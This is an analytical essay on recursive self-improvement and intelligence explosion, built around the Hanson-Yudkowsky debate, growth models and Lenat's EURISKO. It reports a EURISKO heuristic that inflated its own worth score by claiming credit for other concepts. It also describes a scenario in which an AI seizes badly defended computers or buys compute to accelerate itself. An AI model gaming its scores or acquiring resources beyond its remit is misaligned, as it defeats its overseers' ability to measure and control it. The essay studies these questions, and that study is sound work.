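# Improving Tools versus Improving the Thinker in Recursive Self-Improvement

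## Improving tools and improving the thinker: the question and its terms

In recursive self-improvement, a system's improvements make it, or its successor, better at making further improvements. The idea comes up mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). An AI that became good at AI research could help build a better AI, which could do the research even better. Some writers expect this loop to produce a sudden, enormous rise in machine intelligence. Others point out that people have always used tools to make better tools, and that growth has still been gradual.

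In a workshop, a smith uses a rough file to make a better file, uses the better file to cut an accurate screw, and uses the screw to build a lathe that cuts screws more accurately than any hand could. The workshop can improve this way for generations while the human brain that plans the work keeps the same memory and speed. A program that improves programs can also be set to work on its own source code. When it finds a better way to search for improvements, it uses that method in its next search, so its loop has no counterpart to the smith's unchanging brain.

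*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over how much that difference matters. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began with a general form of the workshop's loop. One type of tool "aids" another when people use it to improve the other, and the aid can run in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A. When the circle is short and the aid is strong, a whole set of tools can improve quickly together. In Hanson's view, the record shows that these storms of mutual improvement usually die down soon, and that no more than three in human history changed the growth rate of the world economy by much for long.

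### Good's argument, and the objection from history

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Irving John Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

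"Unquestionably" is too strong. Grant the definition, and it follows that the first machine can design a better one. It doesn't follow that the second improvement is as large as the first. Suppose each machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as the predecessor improved on the one before. The machines then get better forever, and the total never exceeds twice the first step. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the missing premise a name, the proportionality thesis: a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that one can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes Chalmers calling this the key issue, and builds his own treatment around it. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in Berkeley.)

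If an intelligence explosion needed only a loop in which improvements help make further improvements, civilization should already have had one. Engineers use computers to design the chips for the next computers, and scientists use instruments to build better instruments. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote in 2012 that a machine intelligence improving itself "improves the intelligence that does the improving", which sounds like a sharp break from these earlier loops. According to *When Machines Improve Machines*, the software engineer Ramez Naam had argued in 2010 that the change is less radical than it looks, because people already use their latest technology to build the next generation of it.

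Hanson made the same challenge with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to privately improve a set of tools that aid one another, round after round, until it can "take over the world". He could not recall any small team that had suddenly gained power this way, and he asked why anyone should find the story more reasonable when the tools are AI minds.

This objection works against a careless version of Good's argument, because it shows that a closed loop is not enough to cause an explosion. Some loops could still explode, since two loops can have the same shape and very different strengths. To make progress on the question, we need a way to identify which part of a loop is changing and a way to measure how much effect each change has.

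### Optimizers and their levels

An optimizer is anything that searches for and selects better designs, such as natural selection, a human mind or an AI system. Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* uses the example of a car. If a car's parts were shuffled at random, almost no arrangement would carry anyone anywhere, so a process that regularly produces cars is finding the very few designs that work among a very large number of possible ones. He treats the idea as an approximation, since neither evolution nor people pursue perfectly consistent goals.

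The object level consists of the things an optimizer improves, such as organisms, ploughs, and programs. The meta level is the structure of the optimizer, which determines how it searches. Before humans, cats and butterflies were on the object level, and natural selection and sexual recombination were on the meta level. A cat is far more complicated than the procedure that produced it. In human history, inventions are on the object level and the brain is on the meta level.

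Most feedback stays within one level. A new adaptation makes others possible, and a discovery in chemistry helps chemists make more. Sexual recombination is a rare case of feedback between levels, because evolution produced it and it then changed how evolution searches. An AI that could redesign every part of itself would make such feedback routine.

The levels are easy to tell apart in cats but much harder to tell apart in people. People invented writing and the scientific method, and both change how people search for ideas. Yudkowsky counts science as a meta-level invention whose effect on the brain is comparatively shallow. But if the thinker is a brain together with its notebooks, colleagues and laboratories, then the meta level has been changing for centuries. Much of the dispute is about what counts as part of the thinker, which the terms "object" and "meta" don't define.

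### Narrow and wide senses of recursive self-improvement

Authors also disagree about how much "recursive self-improvement" covers. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s, where it meant self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on tasks. The strictest version is the Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. This agent may rewrite any part of its own code once it has formally proved that the change is beneficial.

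Recent work uses "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), even the narrowest sense of the term includes chip designs and manufacturing processes that AI systems produce for their successors. The wider sense adds improvement through data and through a division of labour among many AI agents, and "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself. In both *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the system that improves can include human researchers, laboratories and computing infrastructure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for the stronger case in which AI systems do much of the work of generating, testing and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction.

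The term "self-improvement" is used even more broadly without the word "recursive". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that maps 1,250 papers, finds it applied to a language model revising its own answer, a model training on text it generated, an agent rewriting its own code, and a system doing AI research. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) offers a way to sort such cases by distinguishing changes that vanish when the task ends from those that persist into later work. It counts a change as recursive development only if it alters the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future changes.

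Recursive self-improvement can also be judged by results. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a system as showing positive recursive gain if the successor it helps to build needs less work to take the next step of similar size, or gets further on the same resources. Recursive self-improvement then requires such gains to continue along a whole sequence of systems. This criterion applies whether the improvement went into a tool or into a thinker, which is an advantage here because the narrow senses build that disputed distinction into the definition and so exclude a workshop regardless of how fast it improves.

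### Gain, and what happens at 1

The gain of a loop, k, is the average amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement sets off. Yudkowsky's simplest illustration, from the 2008 debate, is an optimizing compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions and makes it run faster without changing what it computes. Programmers can write such a compiler in the language it compiles and run it on its own source code to produce a faster compiler. If the faster compiler is then run on the same source code, it produces only a copy of itself because it applies the same optimizations, so the first improvement sets off no others.

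Yudkowsky then changed the example to give the loop a better chance. Let the compiler have so many possible optimizations to try that it always runs out of time. Speed now matters, because a faster compiler gets through more of the search. Say the first pass makes it 20% faster. If results rise in proportion to search (he calls the assumption unrealistic), the extra 20% of searching brings a further 20% of 20%, or 4 percentage points. The compiler is now 24% faster than the original. The next pass brings it to 24.8%, and the passes after that add less and less:

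1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25

So it stops at 25%. The gain is 0.2, and no number of further passes will help.

By the same calculation, one unit of improvement and all the improvement it leads to add up to 1/(1 − k) for any k below 1. At k = 1, each round adds as much as the last, so the total grows steadily without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

| Gain (k) | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
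|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 51 | none |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | about 1,281 | none |

After ten rounds, gains of 0.9 and 1.1 still look fairly similar. After fifty, the process with a gain of 0.9 is nearly finished, while the other is still in its early stages. A loop with k below 1 can still be well worth having, because a gain of 0.9 eventually multiplies the original improvement tenfold.

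Yudkowsky took k from nuclear physics. In a uranium pile, he explains in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, where physicists first achieved a self-sustaining reaction in December 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 the reaction would have levelled off. The doubling took as long as two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. Yudkowsky notes that with the same k from the prompt neutrons alone, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. How fast a loop runs therefore depends on both its gain and its generation time, which is the time one trip round the loop takes.

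Yudkowsky himself points out the comparison's obvious weakness, that improvements aren't all alike the way uranium atoms are. Nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice, so each round needs a new idea. Because k may fall as the easy ideas run out or jump when someone finds a powerful one, it can only be a rough average for an AI.

Even as a rough average, k separates the main forecasts, and Yudkowsky sets out three. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because returns shrink fast. An AI that invests work w in itself gets back only log(w), and reinvesting hardly helps. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the returns go 6.908, 6.915, 6.915. In the "intelligence combustion", which Yudkowsky attributes roughly to Hanson, k is slightly above 1 and AI speeds growth up gradually. He thinks k is also slightly above 1 for the world economy, which has long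 grown roughly exponentially. In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, for instance by rewriting its software, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

His reading of the economy makes the objection from history more exact. On it, civilization's loop does sustain itself, but only just. The figure depends, though, on how long improvements take to feed into further improvements. An economy that grows 3% a year has a k of 1.03 if they take one year and about 2.1 if they take 25, so the growth rate alone can't determine k. A constant k above 1 also produces only exponential growth. Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on a different quantity, the returns exponent r.

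### Four positions and the questions between them

Yudkowsky holds that an AI rewriting its own thinking closes a loop that has been open throughout history, so past growth is a poor guide to what follows. Hanson holds that better minds are one kind of innovation among many, and that an AI project would depend, as earlier toolmakers did, on thousands of small insights from a large community. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras deep-learning library, holds that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in our civilization. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary of his view in which this civilization has been improving itself for a long time. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). A fourth position considers only how strong and how fast the loop is, regardless of what is being improved. *The Economics of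 Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a back-of-the-envelope calculation that the loops in AI research are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be strengthening.

Some of the questions that divide them are historical. Did evolution and human history speed up when the way of searching changed? Did growth rise when people found better ways to invent? How far have writing, notation and computers improved human thinking, as the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart hoped?

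Other questions concern machines. Why does a faster chip or a better algorithm speed up an AI's thinking but not a human's? Did the gains of deep learning come from better learning methods, or from more data and computing power? Where does an AI end and the software around it begin? When AI systems do AI research today, which parts of the process do they improve? If tools can become parts of a thinker, is there any principled way to distinguish the two?

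## The view that rewriting the thinker is a different kind of loop

Hanson had asked why anyone should find self-improving AI more believable than UberTool. Yudkowsky answered in a series of blog posts in late November and early December 2008. He expected AI to gain ability fast, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and locally, inside a single project. He listed five things that can make a process of improvement jump: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and "magic". He took most of his examples of the first three from human history, which is full of them, but his argument depends mainly on recursion.

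### Five sources of sudden gain

In a cascade, one development makes possible another of a different kind. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* uses farming as an example. Farming eventually supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, but Yudkowsky doubted that those people, without writing or telephones, did a hundred times as much useful thinking. He cared more about the developments that followed. Farmers who stay in one place trade repeatedly, which creates debts, and the need to record debts leads to writing. Surplus food also supports cities, where someone can spend a whole life on one subject. He guessed that human intelligence grew out of a similar chain, from modelling other minds to self-modelling, then language, then politics, though fossils don't show the order. A cascade can look like a jump from a distance even if the search never speeds up, because a steady search can hit a run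 of easy steps.

A cycle repeats the same step, feeding each output back in as input. Yudkowsky's example is Fermi's pile. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach a k of 1 between its 56th and 57th layers of graphite and uranium. With layer 57 in place, his team drew out the last control rod a little at a time. After each pull the counters sped up and then levelled off, at first exactly where Fermi had predicted. In mid-afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the trace would keep climbing. The pile ran for 28 minutes, long enough for the reaction to double 14 times, or grow by a factor of about 16,000. At a k of 0.9994, each starting neutron would have led to only about 1,700 in all.

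Someone who reasoned that 57 layers should behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong, but the story doesn't show that AI is near a threshold of its own. Tyrrell, a reader of the post, argued that the story supported Hanson's side, because Fermi knew which layer mattered from a powerful model, and Hanson was the one claiming to have such a model in this debate. Another reader objected that Hanson was only drawing a rough line through a few historical events, but admitted that Yudkowsky had no model that could produce numbers either.

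An insight, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He contrasts this with imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things, and later to add 6 to odd numbers. After enough of these special cases, they can handle nearly every sum they meet, so general addition would bring no advantage and never evolves. Evolution does occasionally find something close to an insight. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make far more kinds of protein than cells were using when it first appeared. Insights can cascade, but they don't cycle, in that repeating what Newton did would not produce a second calculus twice as powerful.

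Recursion begins when an AI's own thinking becomes the problem it works on. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses the old method for its own memory. It can install the new method in itself and do all its later work with it, including the next redesign of its memory. (A computer mouse is a long way from this, though Yudkowsky allowed that a mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point per click would have been another matter.)

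Hal Finney, a professional programmer, wasn't convinced by the memory example. He asked what "better" would mean if the new method stored things well but retrieved them badly, and said he would expect few standard algorithms to improve by much. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and so could judge the trade-offs, while an AI without that knowledge would depend mainly on its programmers. This reply addresses how to judge whether a new method is better, but not how much room for improvement a good memory algorithm has left, which matters more for an intelligence explosion.

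Yudkowsky uses "magic" to mean methods that nobody could have foreseen. He suggests that Victorians asked about the future would have talked about flying machines and gigantic engines, and a few visionaries about space travel, but not about nanotechnology. The people who later thought of nanotechnology had the same kind of brain as the Victorians, so a smarter mind should surprise us more, just as a wolf could never expect a gun. This is the weakest item on the list because it gives a reason to distrust any ceiling on what an AI could do but doesn't describe a mechanism. Unforeseen obstacles are possible too, so it should make a forecaster less certain in both directions.

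Civilization already has cascades, cycles of reinvestment, and insights, and each century produces things that would have surprised people in the century before. Yudkowsky claims that it has never had recursion that changes the thinking itself.

### The link missing from past growth

In his exchange of posts with Hanson, Yudkowsky divided the work behind any solved problem into five levels. For a human inventor, the meta level is the brain's own algorithms, and the one level above it is whatever builds the brain.

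| Level | What it contains | In human history | In an AI that rewrites itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Whatever builds the thinker | Natural selection, roughly constant | Programmers at first, later the AI |
| Cognitive | The thinker's own algorithms | Roughly constant for the last ten thousand years | Open to change |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out, such as science | Growing | Growing |
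| Knowledge | For example, how gravity works | Growing | Growing |
| Object | Particular problems, such as building a bridge | Growing | Growing, and includes the AI's own design |

The argument then runs in five steps:

1. A bridge depends on every level at once. Evolution built the engineer's brain, people with such brains worked out scientific method, and they used it to learn about gravity.
2. The lower levels have fed one another throughout history. Better farming supported more specialists, for instance, and the specialists improved science.
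3. Almost none of this reached the brain's own algorithms, which are the same now as when farming began.
4. The historical record therefore measures what roughly constant brains can do with a growing stock of knowledge. By Yudkowsky's reading, the answer is exponential growth or slightly faster.
5. In an AI that redesigns itself, the output of the bottom row becomes the top row. The record contains no case of this, so anyone who extends the old growth curve has left out a link.

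The third step drew most of the objections. One reader, Pearson, pointed out that brains do change, since people grow new cells in the hippocampus and blind readers of braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that by a constant brain he meant constant rules for learning, which rewire the brain's connections all the time. Tim Tyler argued that brains have been shaping brains for millions of years through the choice of mates. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a cavewoman who falls for a caveman because she foresees that his slightly mutated visual cortex, useless in itself, will make useful mutations possible later. Nobody chooses a mate this way, so mate choice changes which traits selection favours without giving evolution foresight.

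Tyler is partly right, because intelligent choice did affect how later brains turned out. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that no human understood a brain's algorithms well enough to improve them deliberately, and that claim is safe for the period economists measure.

Another reader asked about people editing the genes that build their children's brains, which would close the loop in humans. Yudkowsky expected slow returns, because we know little about how genes affect brains and each round takes about 18 years. He wrote that a generation with an average IQ of 140 would still change society enormously, but would not amount to an intelligence explosion. His answer implies that even a loop that reaches the thinker can be held back by its generation time.

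Yudkowsky thinks people underrate the cognitive level because they can't observe it in themselves. A person can list the facts and methods that helped with a problem, but has no idea how well their hippocampus stores memories or what a better one would do. He says you have to look at a chimpanzee to see the brain's algorithms vary. The comparison shows that the cognitive level matters a lot, but it doesn't show that an AI could easily improve its own cognitive level, because evolution took millions of years to produce the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

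He illustrates the missing link with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received rises in a straight line, to $300 after 30 years. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the total compounds and, assuming each bond costs $100, reaches about $1,645 over the same period. In symbols, y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, whose solution is exponential.

Yudkowsky said that equations like this can't really describe a self-improving AI. One reason is that every reinvested dollar in the bond example earns exactly what the first dollar earned, which amounts to assuming Chalmers's proportionality thesis. So the argument is a good reason not to extend the old curve, but it doesn't by itself provide a new one.

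### Why the loop should fizzle or explode

Yudkowsky predicted that when a long chain of feedback closes on itself, as it would when an AI rewrites itself, "it should either flatline or blow up". For an AI to speed up slowly enough for people to follow, its returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called an extremely narrow keyhole. He argued that history makes this even less likely. Constant evolution produced brains at a steady or rising rate, and constant brains produced technology at an exponential rate or faster. If those two processes were combined, he reasoned, it would be odd for the resulting rate of progress to happen to suit humans.

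A small model shows what this depends on. Let A stand for capability, and suppose it grows according to

dA/dt = cA^r

where c is a constant and r is the returns exponent. At r = 1, growth is exponential. Say that constant thinkers give r = 1 and 3% growth a year, so that capability doubles every 23 years. Now close the loop weakly, so that each doubling of capability also makes the thinker 7% better. That raises r to 1.1. The first doubling takes 22.3 years, the second 20.8, and each one after that is 7% shorter than the last. The doubling times add up to a finite sum, so capability in the model goes to infinity after about 333 years. Yudkowsky is right that even a weak extra link can turn exponential growth into a blow-up. But a link this weak would take centuries to do it, and for the first few decades hardly anyone would notice. His "weeks or hours" has to come from somewhere else, such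 as a much stronger link or a much shorter generation time.

Suppose that constant thinkers give an r of 0.5, and the same weak link raises it to 0.6. With c still at 0.03, the first doubling takes about 27 years, the second 35 and the third 46. Progress continues indefinitely without exploding. The same is true for any r between 0 and 1, so in this model the gentle outcome covers a wide range of values. It depends on a narrow range only if human progress with constant brains already has an r of 1 or very close to it.

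Yudkowsky had doubts about that too. In a postscript to the same post, he wrote that he had called the growth of knowledge exponential out of habit. Goods and productivity do seem to grow that way, but he wasn't sure it made sense to say that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all earlier history. The number of researchers has also grown, so the curve combines the effects of more thinkers and more knowledge. We can't infer from it what r would be for a fixed number of thinkers, which is the value his historical argument depends on.

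Phil Goetz, another reader, called the fizzle-or-explode claim the most important and most controversial in the post. He found it convincing only if the whole process contained no negative feedback, meaning anything that slows growth more as growth speeds up. Goetz also argued that knowledge compounds only when it keeps spreading into new fields. Within one field, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. An AI that kept studying how to improve itself would be working in one field, so he expected its returns to shrink too.

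Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example of negative feedback other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. His own example was bureaucracy, which governments and companies add when times are good and which slows growth until times are bad enough for someone to object. He attributed this problem to human stupidity and conflicting incentives, so he thought an AI would escape it, and he asked why an AI wouldn't simply "stomp on the mechanism".

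That argument works for red tape but is less convincing for obstacles that grow with the AI itself. For example, Goetz suggested in a later comment that societies, governments and AIs all tend to grow to the limit of the complexity they can manage, where their changes keep having unintended effects. A larger program has more parts that a change might break, so a smarter programmer who writes a still larger program may be no better off. Because this problem comes from the program's own size, there is no separate mechanism for the AI to remove.

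Yudkowsky's best answer on diminishing returns is that they depend on how a system searches. Chess programs needed exponentially more computation to climb the rankings, while human players seemed to climb in proportion to their hours of study. He attributed the difference to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, searching the raw tree of possible moves while Kasparov worked with patterns that compress it. If that's right, a sophisticated AI designer could get good returns from a field in which a crude one gets almost none. It doesn't follow that AI design is such a field. Yudkowsky listed, as one of a few "small conceivable loopholes", the possibility that intelligent design of minds meets diminishing returns where blind evolution did not. That possibility covers Goetz's whole objection. He ended the exchange by saying that nobody can determine the size of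 such effects by eye, and that he wanted to see equations with specific numbers.

As Hanson and Yudkowsky continued the debate, Yudkowsky added a way for a slow loop to speed up suddenly. An AI might need fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already identified, but then take over badly defended computers across the internet, or find a business profitable enough to rent ten thousand times more computing power. Even if the extra power made it only ten times faster, fifty years would become five. Every later improvement would also have more effect on the larger machine, much as a neutron is more likely to split an atom in a bigger pile. Taking the computers isn't recursive, but it could push k past 1. This scenario depends on a large stock of spare computing power that the AI isn't already using.

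### EURISKO and recursion without competence

One program, Eurisko, could already improve its own thinking, and no intelligence explosion followed. It grew out of AM, the "Automated Mathematician", an earlier program by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as studying the inverse of any interesting function. AM combined and modified its concepts until it had numbers, multiplication, primes and a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and AM started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even.

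Lenat decided that heuristics written for sets were a poor fit for the new concepts AM had built and that the heuristics had to evolve too, so he developed EURISKO. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that every concept in the program is a record with named slots, including one for its worth on a scale from 0 to 1000. A heuristic is a record of the same kind, so the program can apply any heuristic to any other. Lenat put even the control loop, which picks the next task, into this form so that EURISKO could modify it.

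Lenat tested EURISKO on Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. He entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. EURISKO simulated a battle between two fleets, isolated the differences between them, wrote design rules that would favour the winning fleet, and ran more battles to choose among those rules. After about 10,000 battles it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Nearly all its opponents brought about 20 ships with one huge gun each. EURISKO won the American championship in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules.

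The second win is better evidence of self-improvement than the first. The new rules made many of the old designs illegal or useless, and Lenat told Johnson that they came out only a week or so before the tournament, which wouldn't have been enough time to reach a winning fleet in the first year. But EURISKO still had the general heuristics it had derived from earlier battles. Using one of them, which was to choose a solution that is nearly, but not quite, extreme, it quickly designed a ship that filled a key role in the new fleet. There was a real but small gain, because what EURISKO had learned in one round made the next round faster.

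The program also had a lot of help from Lenat, who went through its results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, threw out heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the 1981 win and EURISKO with 40%. He also said the winning ideas were mostly loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, enough for the ship to fight on as before.

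EURISKO had some success elsewhere. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that it produced some novel designs for three-dimensional electronic devices. In mathematics, it ran for about 500 hours and produced roughly a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. It found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, which Lenat had hoped for.

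EURISKO's changes went worse the closer they came to its own workings. Testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to build and test a dozen concepts to find out whether the heuristic was any good. Changes to the control loop, Lenat wrote, "always resulted in bugs". Johnson describes a heuristic whose worth score kept rising although it did nothing useful. It looked for concepts with high scores and wrote its own name into the slot that recorded their creator. EURISKO could change its own meta level, but it had no reliable way to tell whether a change made that level better or worse.

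Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stalled because it lacked insight, even though it was more recursive than humans or natural selection. In his account, its changes to itself were either blind or came from simple rules, and each improvement led to less than one further improvement, so progress stopped. The history is less clear than he makes it sound. One of his readers understood that EURISKO had never stalled, and that Lenat had got bored with supervising it. If so, the program lost the human judgment it relied on, which would also explain why progress ended.

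Lenat's explanation changed over time. In his paper on EURISKO, he traced part of the trouble to how the programs represented ideas. AM made small edits to short programs in the language LISP, which is so close to mathematics that editing a mathematical concept often produced another good one. The same edits to heuristics nearly always produced useless rules, so he designed a new language in which small changes would usually make sense. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's limit to its failure to discover powerful new heuristics for each field it opened up. Haase, who followed up this work at MIT, noted in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

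Lenat eventually concluded that his programs knew too little. He turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this plausible and inferred that if knowledge matters more than architecture, an intelligence explosion driven by better architecture is less likely. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He considered English words typed into a database to be fake knowledge, because the system had none of the algorithms that give such words meaning in a human head.

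Yudkowsky and Lenat agreed that EURISKO needed more than access to its own heuristics. Yudkowsky thought it needed better thinking, which a good enough program might supply for itself, while Lenat thought it needed a great deal of outside information, which rewriting its own code wouldn't have supplied. EURISKO's case doesn't show which of them was right, because the program had too little of both.

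Yudkowsky compared a new AI to a baby. He thought that even with a closed loop it would flatline almost at once if left to improve itself, so people would have to push it along until it was competent enough to take over. EURISKO's failure is consistent with this view, but any other failure could be too, since any AI that stalls could be called not yet competent. The view is testable only if we specify the required level of competence in advance. Yudkowsky did describe one, though not in numbers. He expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do it, and could rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own source code.

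## The view that better minds are one kind of innovation among many

"Fund UberTool?" is the first of the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published together. In it, Hanson asks the reader to play a venture capitalist deciding whether to back UberTool, the imaginary company whose tools improve one another. UberTool plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself, and to concentrate on tools that make its own tool developers more productive. It will stay closed until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor, so Hanson asks what it would take to believe that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

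UberTool's plan has a closed loop with compounding gains, run in secret, which is most of what makes self-improving AI sound alarming, but it doesn't involve rewriting a mind. Anyone who dismisses the plan but still worries about AI has to explain what AI adds. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains or human brains. If an innovation looked much larger than farming, he saw no reason why it shouldn't have at least as large an effect. Hanson could accept that, but the parable leaves open the harder problem of how to recognize such an innovation in advance.

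### Why a secretive team gains so little

Hanson argued that real UberTools fail because a small team can't supply the thousands of small insights that most tools need. Engelbart's laboratory came closest to the UberTool plan, but Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software.

Suppose, for illustration, that an industry has 50 firms, each firm finds ten improvements a year, and each improvement raises productivity by 0.01%. If the firms share everything, productivity doubles in about 14 years. A firm that used only its own discoveries would need almost 700 years. If UberTool copied the other 49 firms and hid its own work, it would be only 1.4% ahead of them after 14 years. To gain a large lead, it would have to find a single improvement worth thousands of ordinary ones, or make discoveries faster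 than all its rivals combined.

According to Hanson, the gap between the best competitor and the rest grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when past wins make the next win easier. It shrinks when competitors can copy one another or need one another's products. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He attributed the less lopsided results mainly to information leaking more easily.

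Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its further work or changes its structure. He thought this explained much of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would build on past wins better than human teams with tools would.

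### Why reserve the name "recursive"?

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post about recursion, Hanson explained why he resisted the word "recursive". He wrote that many important innovations let people deliberately change something they had previously just inherited. (Plant breeding would be one example, since it let farmers choose the traits of their crops.) Each addition to the list of changeable things makes it easier to improve everything else, and any of them might have raised the growth rate, though very few did. He asked why the name "recursive" should be reserved for changes to our mental architecture, which on this view are one more addition to the list.

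In the same comment he objected to Yudkowsky's suggestion that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage, arguing that an office worker with modern software is surely more than 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only "reinvestable improvement", the kind that goes into better tools for making better tools, and that office work doesn't qualify. Yudkowsky also doubted that computer science would be terribly far behind without the mouse, since some programmers still prefer Emacs, an old text editor that they can run entirely from the keyboard.

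This reply is sensible, but it is a large concession. If the mouse falls short because too little of its benefit goes back into invention, then a mouse and a rewritten brain differ in gain (k), and a good enough tool could have a gain as high as a better brain's. Yudkowsky's later definition gives this reading some support. In *New report*, which announced his 2013 treatment of the subject, he called the key issue returns on cognitive reinvestment and counted more computing power and faster computers as investments alongside better algorithms.

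Yudkowsky expected the largest gains from changes to the mind because, in his diagram of levels, a change nearer the root affects everything that depends on it. Hanson called this "meta-level determinism", the theory that growth rates depend mainly on how deep into the optimizer an innovation reaches. He complained that Yudkowsky gave no theoretical argument for ranking innovations this way, and he thought that farming and industry fit the ranking poorly.

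Hanson conceded that the more meta of two innovations is probably the stronger one, all else equal. But he thought this tendency was too weak to support a forecast about AI, since the strength of an innovation also depends on whether anyone knows how to use it well. An AI might be able to change every part of its own design and still lack the wisdom to make useful changes. Yudkowsky had already made a similar point, comparing a weak AI with access to its own code to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. Both expected little from access alone, but they disagreed about how much a competent AI with that access would find to improve.

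Yudkowsky felt that the phrase "meta-level determinism" read too much into his view. He hadn't thought of farming when considering major innovations, or thought to derive predictions about growth rates. He wanted to know how fast a process finds better designs, which the size of a population or a harvest may not measure. Better weapons, for example, take ingenuity to design but if anything reduce the population. He also agreed that most of the historical record would consist of ordinary innovations making others possible, because changes to the meta level are so rare.

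Hanson asked why we should worry that a future change at the meta level will speed up growth if past ones don't line up with the times when growth sped up. He couldn't see how Yudkowsky could be so confident in abstractions that he couldn't connect to the historical record. Yudkowsky replied that it depended on how much weight he put on the abstractions. He wanted to use them only for easy questions, such as whether to expect rabbit fossils in Precambrian rock, or whether the curves of self-improvement fall in the narrow range that would allow a smooth takeoff. The growth model in the previous section shows that the second question is not easy.

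### How much a coarse trend can rule out

Hanson used past jumps in the world economy's growth rate to forecast that the next big innovation would make the economy double every month. Yudkowsky objected that this forecast was the same for very different inventions. He found it plausible that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, would lead the economy to double about every seven years. He thought a doubling time of one month was far too fast for the drugs and far too slow for an AI that rewrites its own code.

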